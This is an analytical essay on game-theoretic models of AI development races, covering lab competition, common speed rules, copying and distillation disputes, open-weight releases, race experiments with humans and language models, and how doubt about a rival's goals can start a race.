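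The differences come from how much safety a lab demands for waiting another month. Gan measures safety by *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the labs accept a month's delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly rate at which they discount later income.

A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it waits only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by three times as much, 0.75 points. Competition raises that threshold to about 8.3 points, because each month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

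A common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. Ending the contest, with no other change, achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the drop. If each lab first starts counting all the risk it adds, ending the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the drop. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for 65 percent.

These shares are smaller when AI is less dangerous to begin with. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is counted first and 20 percent when it is counted second, or 44 percent on average.

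For countries with different goals, the most relevant figure is the one that removes the contest first. If their goals didn't overlap at all, there would be no contest, but each side would still ignore the danger it creates for the other. In Gan's model, that leaves a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. In the less dangerous case, the chance is about 10 percent, compared with 4. Perfectly compatible goals would therefore leave about twice the risk that an agreement would, though far less than a race would.

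A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs adopts the rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three.

Devoting more computing power to safety doesn't replace a limit on speed either. If every lab raises the share it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but lets each lab choose its own pace.

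### What happens if labs publish everything

In one arrangement, Gan's three labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. Every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so they all work from a shared frontier.

No lab can then get ahead, which ends the contest. Publication also removes the hazard externality. When labs keep their findings private, a lab that speeds up its arrival by a month gets the whole benefit of that month but bears only a third of the hazard it adds. When the frontier is shared, a lab's research moves every lab forward, so the same extra research brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much, while it still bears a third of the added hazard. It therefore weighs time against danger in the same proportion as the industry does. Total research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power, compared with 0.33 percent if only the contest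 ends.

Real publication would fall short of this in at least three ways:

- A lab that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime, so part of the contest returns.
- Labs can keep some research private, and that research again gives them a reason to hurry.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

The result also determines only how much research the labs do in total, not which lab does it. It applies to publishing capability findings. Publishing safety findings, or letting outsiders check how much computing power goes to safety, would not have the same effect.

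For two countries, foreign access is the main difficulty. A diffusion country might welcome a shared frontier because it could concentrate on putting the results to use, but a frontier country would be giving up what it counts as winning. Partial copying and the release of finished models raise different problems because the leader keeps some of its advantage.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

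The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The model assumes that labs race this fast, and calculates how strong the contest must be for them to do so and how long the same labs would take under a common rule.

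The results also depend on the assumptions that computing power doubles every six months, that the commercial prize makes up half of what the labs have at stake, and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The assumed rate at which safety research reduces the danger comes from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent.

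The main pattern holds under some changes to these inputs. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule extends it to 84 months, and ending the contest still removes 65 of the 71 points that the rule would remove. But if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, makes labs choose the assumed 50 percent. When the danger is that low, impatience and the hazard externality alone push labs past 50 percent.

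The labs are also firms rather than states. A government may care about harm to its own citizens that a lab would ignore, which would make the hazard externality smaller. It can also regulate its labs, and it may want to win for military reasons. The split between the contest and the externality should carry over to countries, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

The model leaves out the rewards of wide use. Its labs use some of their computing power to serve customers but earn nothing from it. When they slow frontier development, almost all the computing power this frees goes to serving customers with existing models. A lab or country whose goal is wide use would count this as a gain, so it might accept a common rule more readily than the model predicts, unless it thinks that only better models will attract users.

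### The dangers of racing to spread AI

In the two-prize example, deployment is dangerous only because it uses resources that could go to safety, but wide use can also cause harm directly. Gan assumes that half the danger at full speed comes from training stronger models and half from having capable models in use. Pausing research stops the first source immediately, while the second shrinks only as safety knowledge improves. In Gan's model, the danger doesn't depend on how many people use AI, so the model can't be used to estimate how much danger a rush to deploy would add.

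Competition for users encourages some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build products on a language model from a single provider. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. Such accidents cost the agency money and damage its reputation, so it pays for extra safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals.

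Firms therefore invest *more* in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Each firm counts the business it takes from competitors as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains much less from it. The same incentive makes AI labs neglect safety in a race, but here it increases investment in safety because safety wins business.

Suppose that the firms' products are moderate substitutes, with a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that doubling the safety data halves the excess accidents. Under the paper's formulas, two firms that pay for their own safety training use about 15 percent more data than would be best for the industry, and five firms use about 53 percent more. But stronger competition leaves each of the five with smaller profits to protect, so each uses about 17 percent less data than each of the two, and its product is less safe.

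The provider of the underlying model may also do too little safety training. This training helps every firm that uses the model, but each firm negotiates its fee separately, and the provider recovers only part of the benefit. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more training. This matters when a country's goal is diffusion, because spreading one model through the whole economy also spreads that model's faults.

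Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and the market incentive is much weaker for harms that don't fall on the buyer. For example, when someone uses AI to make sexual images of a real person without consent, the victim isn't the customer, so the company may lose no sales by allowing it. Developers' own rules may not make up for this weak incentive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' published risk management frameworks give less emphasis to such images and to unlawful surveillance.

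When misuse is deliberate, the buyer may want the harm. Even honest buyers may not pay for strong safeguards, because filters use extra computing power and monitoring can interfere with legitimate research. A hospital, for example, wants its AI system to read scans correctly, but it gains almost nothing if the system refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

Companies do some of this work anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, most of which cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so buyer demand isn't the only influence on them. It also finds that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain and that there are no standardized outside audits. Fines can supply some of the missing incentive. In Tsoy's model, firms invest more in safety when fines for accidents are higher. But this works for harms a firm can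 survive and pay for, and a catastrophe may not be one of them.

Spending on reliability can also make a diffusion country look more careful than it is. In the two-prize example, work that makes a product reliable counts as deployment because it wins users. Suppose a quarter of the diffusion country's deployment effort of 0.256 goes to such work. An observer who counted this work as safety would put the country's safety share at 0.74, but only 0.68 would help prevent a catastrophe.

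## Followers who copy, adopt or gamble

A country that loses the race to build a new AI system may still be able to buy access to the winner's system, download it or copy it. This makes losing less bad, so a follower has less reason to take risks. But copying can also bring the follower closer while the race is still on, which leaves the leader less time for safety work. Which effect is larger depends partly on what the follower wants.

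### When waiting beats racing

Each competitor in a race wants to be first, whereas in a waiting game each would rather let somebody else go first. Economists have long studied the two together, as in Dasgupta's *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games* (1988).

Cheap copying can turn a race into a waiting game. Suppose building an advanced AI system costs 30 points and copying one costs nothing. With the values used earlier, a frontier country gets 100 − 30 = 70 points by building first and 20 by coming second, so it builds at once. A diffusion country gets 60 − 30 = 30 points by building first and 40 by copying, so it would rather wait.

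If both countries have diffusion goals, each hopes that the other will build. Suppose they discount later payoffs at 10 percent a year. Putting off a payoff of 30 costs a country 3 points a year, but it gains 10 points if its rival builds in the meantime. The cost and the gain balance when the rival builds at a rate of 30 percent a year. If both build at that rate, the first system takes 20 months to appear on average, although either country could have built it immediately. (In other equilibria, one country builds at once because it knows that the other never will.)

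Countries wait less when copying loses them more points. If copying loses a country 5 points, the average wait is 10 months. If it loses them more than 10, each country would rather build than copy, and the race returns. Patents also discourage waiting, because they make copying harder. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar find that patents reduce delays and encourage firms to experiment.

A single frontier country ends the waiting, because it gains so little from coming second. It builds while the diffusion country waits to copy, which is about as peaceful as a race between countries with different goals can be. A long wait between two diffusion countries might be even better for safety, though, if they used the time to study the risks.

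The waiting country depends on getting the technology afterwards, and the leader may not want to share it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, find that equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations but not major ones. If either of two firms would refuse to license an innovation, the firm that obtains it will be one that would refuse. If countries behave like these firms, a waiting country could buy its rival's older models but not the one that put the rival ahead. It would have to copy that model without permission or build its own.

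### Two opposed effects on the leader's safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with a known lead, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Copying lowers both the lead and the enmity. The model doesn't include copying, so the figures here are illustrations.

| What the follower can copy | Lead | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
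| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| The finished system, after the race | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The finished system, and some research during the race | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The finished system, and nearly all research during the race | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Nearly all research during the race, but not the finished system | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.025 |

Copying makes the leader more careful if it reduces the follower's enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. For example, if enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a quarter of its former level, the leader becomes more careful as long as its lead stays above 0.05.

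The effect of copying therefore depends on when it happens. A promise to share the finished system reduces the follower's fear of losing without narrowing the lead. Research stolen during the race brings the follower closer but guarantees it nothing if it loses.

The follower's goal matters too, because a copy is worth more to some countries than to others. Suppose copying halves the lead from 0.2 to 0.1. For a diffusion follower, copying also raises the value of second place from 40 to 55, since its hospitals and factories get a better system sooner. Its enmity falls from 0.33 to 0.08, and the leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 1, which removes the risk of catastrophe. A frontier follower benefits less from a copy, so the value of second place rises only from 20 to 25. Its enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.75, and the leader's safety drops from 0.25 to 0.13, which raises the risk of catastrophe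 from 75 to 87 percent.

A shorter lead can also make both sides hurry. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a two-stage patent race in which the leader does research more intensively than the follower, and both speed up if the follower catches up. The model leaves out safety, but if some of the extra speed came from skipping tests, both competitors would become more dangerous.

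### The follower that gambles

Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts that the leader's safety falls steadily as the follower gets closer. Stafford and colleagues find a more complicated pattern in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a very hostile follower cuts corners when it is close behind.

The same follower does not gamble on a risky technology while it is far behind, so copying that closes only part of the gap could lead it to start gambling. If it catches up completely, the shared risk falls again.

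So a leader with a very hostile rival might be in more danger from a rival slightly behind than from one that is level. This is a reason to distrust the simple formula when the lead is close to zero, where it predicts that the leader takes no precautions.

Stafford and colleagues also find that when states are holding back the riskiest technologies, sharing safety techniques can reduce the danger less than expected, or even increase it, because states respond by taking more risks. Suppose nobody uses a technology that has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a leader's published safety research cuts that chance to 5 percent and a follower then decides to deploy the technology, the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 5 percent.

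### When the leader pauses and the follower doesn't

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant areas. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused never causes one. Racing against a rival that pauses gives a country 0.15 of extra capability.

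A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. *W* is the stake as a share of the value of winning. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard pauses too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)·(1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*))·*P* − 1.

Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and *P* is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The larger *σ* is, the more luck matters. With *σ* = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives *P* = 88 percent. Roussel and colleagues interpret *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so *σ* works more like the opposite of decisiveness.

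There are four possible results. Both countries race, both pause, or the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". In the remaining case, each country pauses only if it expects the other to pause, so the result depends on trust. If *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, their formulas give these ranges for *C*:

| Lead | Both race | Only the laggard races | Depends on trust | Both pause |
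|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |

If a frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 and thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, it pauses even though its rival races. If copying halves the lead, the frontrunner races too.

Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same *W* and *C*. To extend their model to different goals, suppose either country loses 100 points in a catastrophe. The frontier country then has a *W* of 0.8 and a *C* of 1, and the diffusion country has a *W* of 0.33 and a *C* of 1.67. The diffusion country's *C* is higher because the same loss is larger relative to its prize of 60. As before, copying halves the lead and raises the value of second place by 5 points for a frontier country and 15 for a diffusion country.

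| Leader | Follower | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Frontier | Only the follower races, 5.7% risk | Both race, 15% risk |
| Diffusion | Frontier | Only the follower races, 5.7% risk | Only the follower races, 9.3% risk |
| Frontier | Diffusion | Both pause, no risk | Both pause, no risk |
| Diffusion | Diffusion | Both pause, no risk | Both pause, no risk |

The follower's goal again matters most. A frontier country is not willing to pause when it follows, but it is when it leads, except in the race that copying makes closer. That is the only race where the leader's goal matters, because a diffusion leader still pauses there.

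These results may understate how much a leader gives up by pausing. A leader that pauses with a lead of 0.2 still beats a racing rival 62 percent of the time, so "pausing" here resembles careful development more than a moratorium. If it meant stopping work altogether, the rival would almost certainly win. Roussel and colleagues also mention that the loser of a real race might still build its own system, and that countries choose repeatedly instead of once.

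They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes American opinion polls, open letters from researchers, and new safety institutes in Britain, the United States and South Korea. In their model, however, the laggard needs more persuading than the frontrunner. If the United States leads and China follows, polls of Americans are little help in judging whether China would accept a moratorium.

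### Giving the model away

A developer can make copying unnecessary by releasing an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something equally good. A state agency might steal the model, train its own on the model's outputs or use a foreign alternative, but a small hospital that wants to defend its network usually can't.

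Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for the model, while defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, there is a 39 percent chance that a sophisticated adversary still has no substitute, and a 50 percent chance that a defender has none. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release therefore adds more to defenders' expected capability than to sophisticated adversaries'. But it adds the most for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

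Release isn't always the best policy. Commey compares controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends heavily on the range of assumptions tested. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, though the safeguards may still deter casual misuse. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them.

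A head start for defenders helps only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose deployment takes six months on average and the head start also lasts six months. With Commey's figure for how quickly adversaries find a substitute, a defender would have only a 52 percent chance of being ready in time. Without a scheduled release, the chance would be 68 percent.

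In a race between countries, a rival government is one of the sophisticated users. If it needs about a year to match a model, releasing that model immediately gives away about a year of the leader's advantage. Releasing an older model that the rival has nearly matched gives away much less, but still makes second place more valuable to a country that wants wide use. This is close to the table row in which the follower can copy only finished systems and the leader can choose complete safety. The benefit would be smaller if the follower lacked the chips to run the model for millions of users.

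Publishing every finding immediately ends the contest for Gan's labs, but releasing finished models doesn't, because a developer keeps its head start on the next model. Release also gives the current model to people who may remove its safeguards, which is a serious problem when the least careful capable user determines the risk of misuse.

### Copying by distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, through millions of requests, and that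 this significantly shortened their development times and lowered their costs.

The Chinese government rejects the accusation. Its Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

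The dispute is partly about how much distillation contributes, which also matters for the race. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes a weaker claim, quoted in Just Security, that it is "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

The agencies say DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. Those two could have contributed to later versions, but not to the original R1, which was released in early 2025. The error makes it harder to judge how much the American models contributed, though it doesn't refute the wider accusation.

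If distillation is the core of a follower's strategy, the follower's progress depends on the leader's. A leader that slowed down would then also slow its rival, and would lose less of its lead than the models with fixed capabilities predict. The agencies' claim thus weakens the common argument that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down. That argument is stronger if distillation only supplements research that Chinese companies could continue on their own.

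Copying can also spread capability without the accompanying safety work. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safety guardrails. That is plausible, since a company that collects answers about programming learns little about which requests to refuse. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and a company that copies a model can add its own safeguards. White House adviser Michael Kratsios also warned about lost guardrails in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but he meant those that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which have little to do with preventing catastrophe.

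The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly change the answers those accounts receive so that the data is less useful. If this works, it protects the lead, which should allow the leader to be more careful when the rival is a frontier follower. But it could backfire with a diffusion follower, which may decide to build its own models if it can no longer copy.

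Limits on chips add to the incentive to copy. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review describes increasingly sophisticated distillation while China wants to offset those limits.

A leader could in principle prevent distillation and still sell ordinary access, which would keep second place attractive without shortening the lead. But American companies now restrict access by region as well, and the agencies say Chinese companies get around this by using gray-market intermediaries. A legitimate Chinese hospital or factory therefore can't rely on access to the leading American models, whatever its government's goal.

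### What people do when they fall behind

Two experiments test whether followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played competing companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front when it ended won 100 units of experimental money.

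Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent at both higher levels.

The opponent's behavior was the clearest influence in that analysis. Among people who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

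The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and only when the analysis controls for each person's first choice. When the person had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that being ahead instead raised the odds by about a fifth. The analysis of position was also exploratory, done after the planned hypotheses had failed.

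The rules make it hard to know why someone who was behind chose Unsafe. They may have been gambling to catch up, like Stafford and colleagues' hostile follower. But because losers never suffered setbacks, someone who had given up could also choose Unsafe every time for the higher payment. A country that gives up on the frontier would affect safety very differently from one that gambles to reach it.

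Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game, with 60 records of play for each model. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for humans. Pham and colleagues also reran the main analysis of the human data and got almost identical estimates, which confirms the calculation but not its interpretation.

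In races with three to five players, falling behind mattered for one small model and hardly at all for another:

| Position before the choice | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| In front or tied for first | 19.7% | 83.6% |
| In the middle | 30.4% | 84.8% |
| Last | 33.1% | 86.5% |

When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed. It chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when in front and 50 percent when last. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal reflects how players got into the lead. The same problem affects the human results, because people weren't assigned their positions at random.

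The models may also have sometimes made mistakes about the race. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Instructions had much larger effects than position did. Seven models, including two outside the main comparison, were tested with six descriptions of an executive's attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

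Both experiments varied players' positions in the race but not their goals. Everyone competed for the same 100 units, and second place earned none of them. An experiment on different goals could promise some players 75 units for second place and others nothing. It should also make a setback wipe out both players' earnings, so that anyone who chose Unsafe would have something to lose, even if they were behind.

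## Rivals who do not know each other's goals

In the models so far, each country knows what the other wants. Real governments have to guess, and a wrong guess can start a race between two countries that would both rather be careful. A model with only two choices for each country is enough to calculate how much doubt it takes to start such a race.

### A choice between two speeds

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose how to develop AGI. Each country can keep to a careful baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. In the model, one of them is certain to get AGI.

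The country that gets it first receives *A*. The other receives *B*, the value of using AGI that somebody else has built. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country comes first against an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. A country can therefore expect these payoffs:

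| Country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | ½*A* + ½*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | ½*A* + ½*B* − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the country should too. Its chance of coming first rises from *x* to one half, and *c* appears in both rows, so it pays nothing extra. If the rival is careful, accelerating raises the country's chance by the same amount but brings on the cost *c*. The country then gains by accelerating only if

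(0.5 − *x*)·(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When the gain is larger than the cost, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off by *c* if neither did. When the cost is larger than the gain, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria. Either both countries are careful, or both accelerate because each expects the other to.

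The stake is the difference *A* − *B*. Suppose *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10 points, which could represent an added 2.5 percent chance of losing 400 points. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so the boundary between the two games is a stake of 50 points, where the expected gain from accelerating equals *c*.

Abraham and colleagues list two limitations of their model that matter when countries have different goals. The model gives every country the same payoffs, and it combines the rewards of developing AGI with those of spreading and adopting it. They suggest separating these rewards, since the United States may be more focused on frontier models and China on widespread use, though whether China is racing to AGI is disputed.

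### One eager country is enough

The model extends easily to unequal stakes. If both countries have a stake of 40, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 points and loses 10, so both can hold back.

Stakes of 70 and 10 have the same average but lead to a different result. The first country would gain 14 points by accelerating and lose 10, so it accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would gain only 2 points, so it would never start a race. But once the first accelerates, the second loses the 10 points whether or not it joins in, so it accelerates too to gain the 2 points. Both end up 10 points worse off than if they had both been careful.

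Mutual restraint is possible only if both countries' stakes are below 50. As in Polborn's model, a very low stake in one country can't make up for a very high stake in the other.

The second country follows because a second racer adds no danger in this model. Abraham and colleagues note that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. Suppose each country loses 10 points if one accelerates and 15 if both do. The country with a stake of 10 would then stay careful, because 2 points is less than the extra 5 it would lose by accelerating, and each country would lose only 10. Two countries with stakes of 40 could still avoid the loss entirely, but if they raced, each would lose 15.

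### When the rival has time to respond

A country with a stake of 70 can also hold back if it expects its rival to notice and respond. Abraham and colleagues model this with repeated rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from their AI work. In one arrangement, both countries are careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate in every later round.

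Suppose that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each month and that interim returns don't depend on the countries' choices. A country that breaks the arrangement gains 14 points only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. It loses 10 points whenever AGI arrives, because at least one country is accelerating from then on. If the rival responds after *n* months, breaking the arrangement pays only if

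14·(1 − 0.9^*n*) > 10.

The countries can hold back as long as each would notice the other's acceleration within 11 months. With a stake of 100, the limit falls to six months. If AGI instead has a 50% chance of arriving each month, a country with a stake of 70 holds back only if its rival would respond within a month.

Restraint is also easier to sustain when careful development brings higher returns in the meantime, according to Abraham and colleagues. This might help a country with a diffusion goal, if its hospitals and factories buy more from developers whose systems are reliable. But if faster development brings better products sooner, the interim returns favor racing.

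### How much doubt starts a race

Return to a single choice, and suppose a country with a stake of 40 doesn't know its rival's stake. It thinks there is a probability *q* that the rival is accelerating. Accelerating is worth 8 points in either case, but it adds a cost of 10 only if the rival is careful. The country therefore accelerates if

8 > 10·(1 − *q*), or *q* > 20%.

Such a country would never start a race against a rival it trusted, but it joins one if it sees a slightly more than one in five chance that the rival can't be trusted. For any stake *V*, the threshold probability is 1 − (0.5 − *x*)·*V*/*c*.

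| Country's own stake | Chance that the rival is racing at which the country accelerates |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 80% |
| 20 | Above 60% |
| 40 | Above 20% |
| 48 | Above 4% |
| More than 50 | Any |

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two players who each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each player's first choice is almost always that neither arms, but each would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small probability that a player wants to arm no matter what the other does. Under some conditions, this small probability sets off a chain of suspicion that makes an arms race certain.

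The extended RAND model can produce the same result. Suppose each country knows its own stake but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 51. There is a 2 percent chance that the rival's stake is above 50, in which case it will certainly race. That is enough to make a country with a stake above about 49 race too. This raises the chance that the rival races to about 4 percent, so countries with stakes above about 48 also race. The same reasoning applies all the way down to the smallest stakes, so in the only equilibrium every country races, whatever its stake. Yet 96 percent of the time, both countries have stakes below 50 and would prefer that neither raced.

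The chain depends on some countries having stakes just below the line. Suppose instead that a country's stake is 70 with a probability of 2 percent and 20 otherwise. A country with a stake of 20 needs a suspicion above 60 percent before it races, so it can hold back, and the fear does not spread. A rival with a vague or middling goal may therefore cause more trouble than one that is very probably content with wide use but has a slight chance of being a committed racer.

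Baliga and Sjöström find that if committed racers are rare enough, letting the players exchange messages creates an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. The messages don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. But announcing peaceful intentions may not be enough, since a country that plans to race also benefits from a careful rival.

### Which information helps

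A government can learn how capable its rival is, how fast it is moving, or how careful it is. None of these facts directly reveals the rival's goal, and learning any of them can make a race more or less dangerous.

#### Capabilities

Albert Einstein said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he would have "done nothing for the bomb." Emery-Xu and colleagues use this example to show how a mistaken belief about a rival's progress can drive a race.

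In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck also affects who wins. When both states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect usually outweighs the second, so risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in highly decisive races.

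That exception doesn't seem to apply everywhere. The race that Armstrong and colleagues model is as decisive as a race can be, yet in their example the risk was still lower when capabilities were public than when they were private.

Knowing about capabilities also changes how much suspicion a country can tolerate. Suppose a country with a stake of 40 learns that the two sides are far apart. Accelerating might raise its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 2 points, so it would hold back until it was 80 percent sure that its rival was racing. If it learns instead that the two are nearly level in a decisive race, accelerating might add 30 percentage points, which is worth 12 points, so it would accelerate even against a rival it fully trusted.

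#### Hidden progress

AI developers often have stronger models than the ones they have released. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the model, and it earns no profit and creates no risk. Firms can agree to develop only as fast as safety knowledge improves, and to race if they see a rival break the agreement. With a longer lag, a firm that breaks the agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out.

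The following example applies their formulas to invented numbers. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 65 percent and lowers its rival's by a third. Firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. The disaster risk applies whenever the leading model is ahead of safety.

| Yearly disaster risk | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pace with safety |
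|---|---|
| Less than 5% | They can't at any lag |
| 7% | 8 months |
| 10% | 20 months |
| 15% | 44 months |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator, such as METR, working inside the company.

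A diffusion goal might shorten the lag without any such commitment. A country has less hidden capability if it puts each new model into wide use as soon as it can than if it keeps its best models for research or the military.

#### Whether the rival will ever stop

A country may worry that its rival will keep racing even if everyone else stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this fear with two firms that can each stop for good. When one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay. A firm also can't be sure that its rival would ever stop. A rational firm would like to stop if its rival does too.

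In one of their numerical examples, if time is measured in years, racing brings disaster after a year on average. With an average delay of two years, the formulas give three possibilities:

- If each firm thinks there is less than a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, they race until disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop immediately or race until disaster.
- Above 17 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

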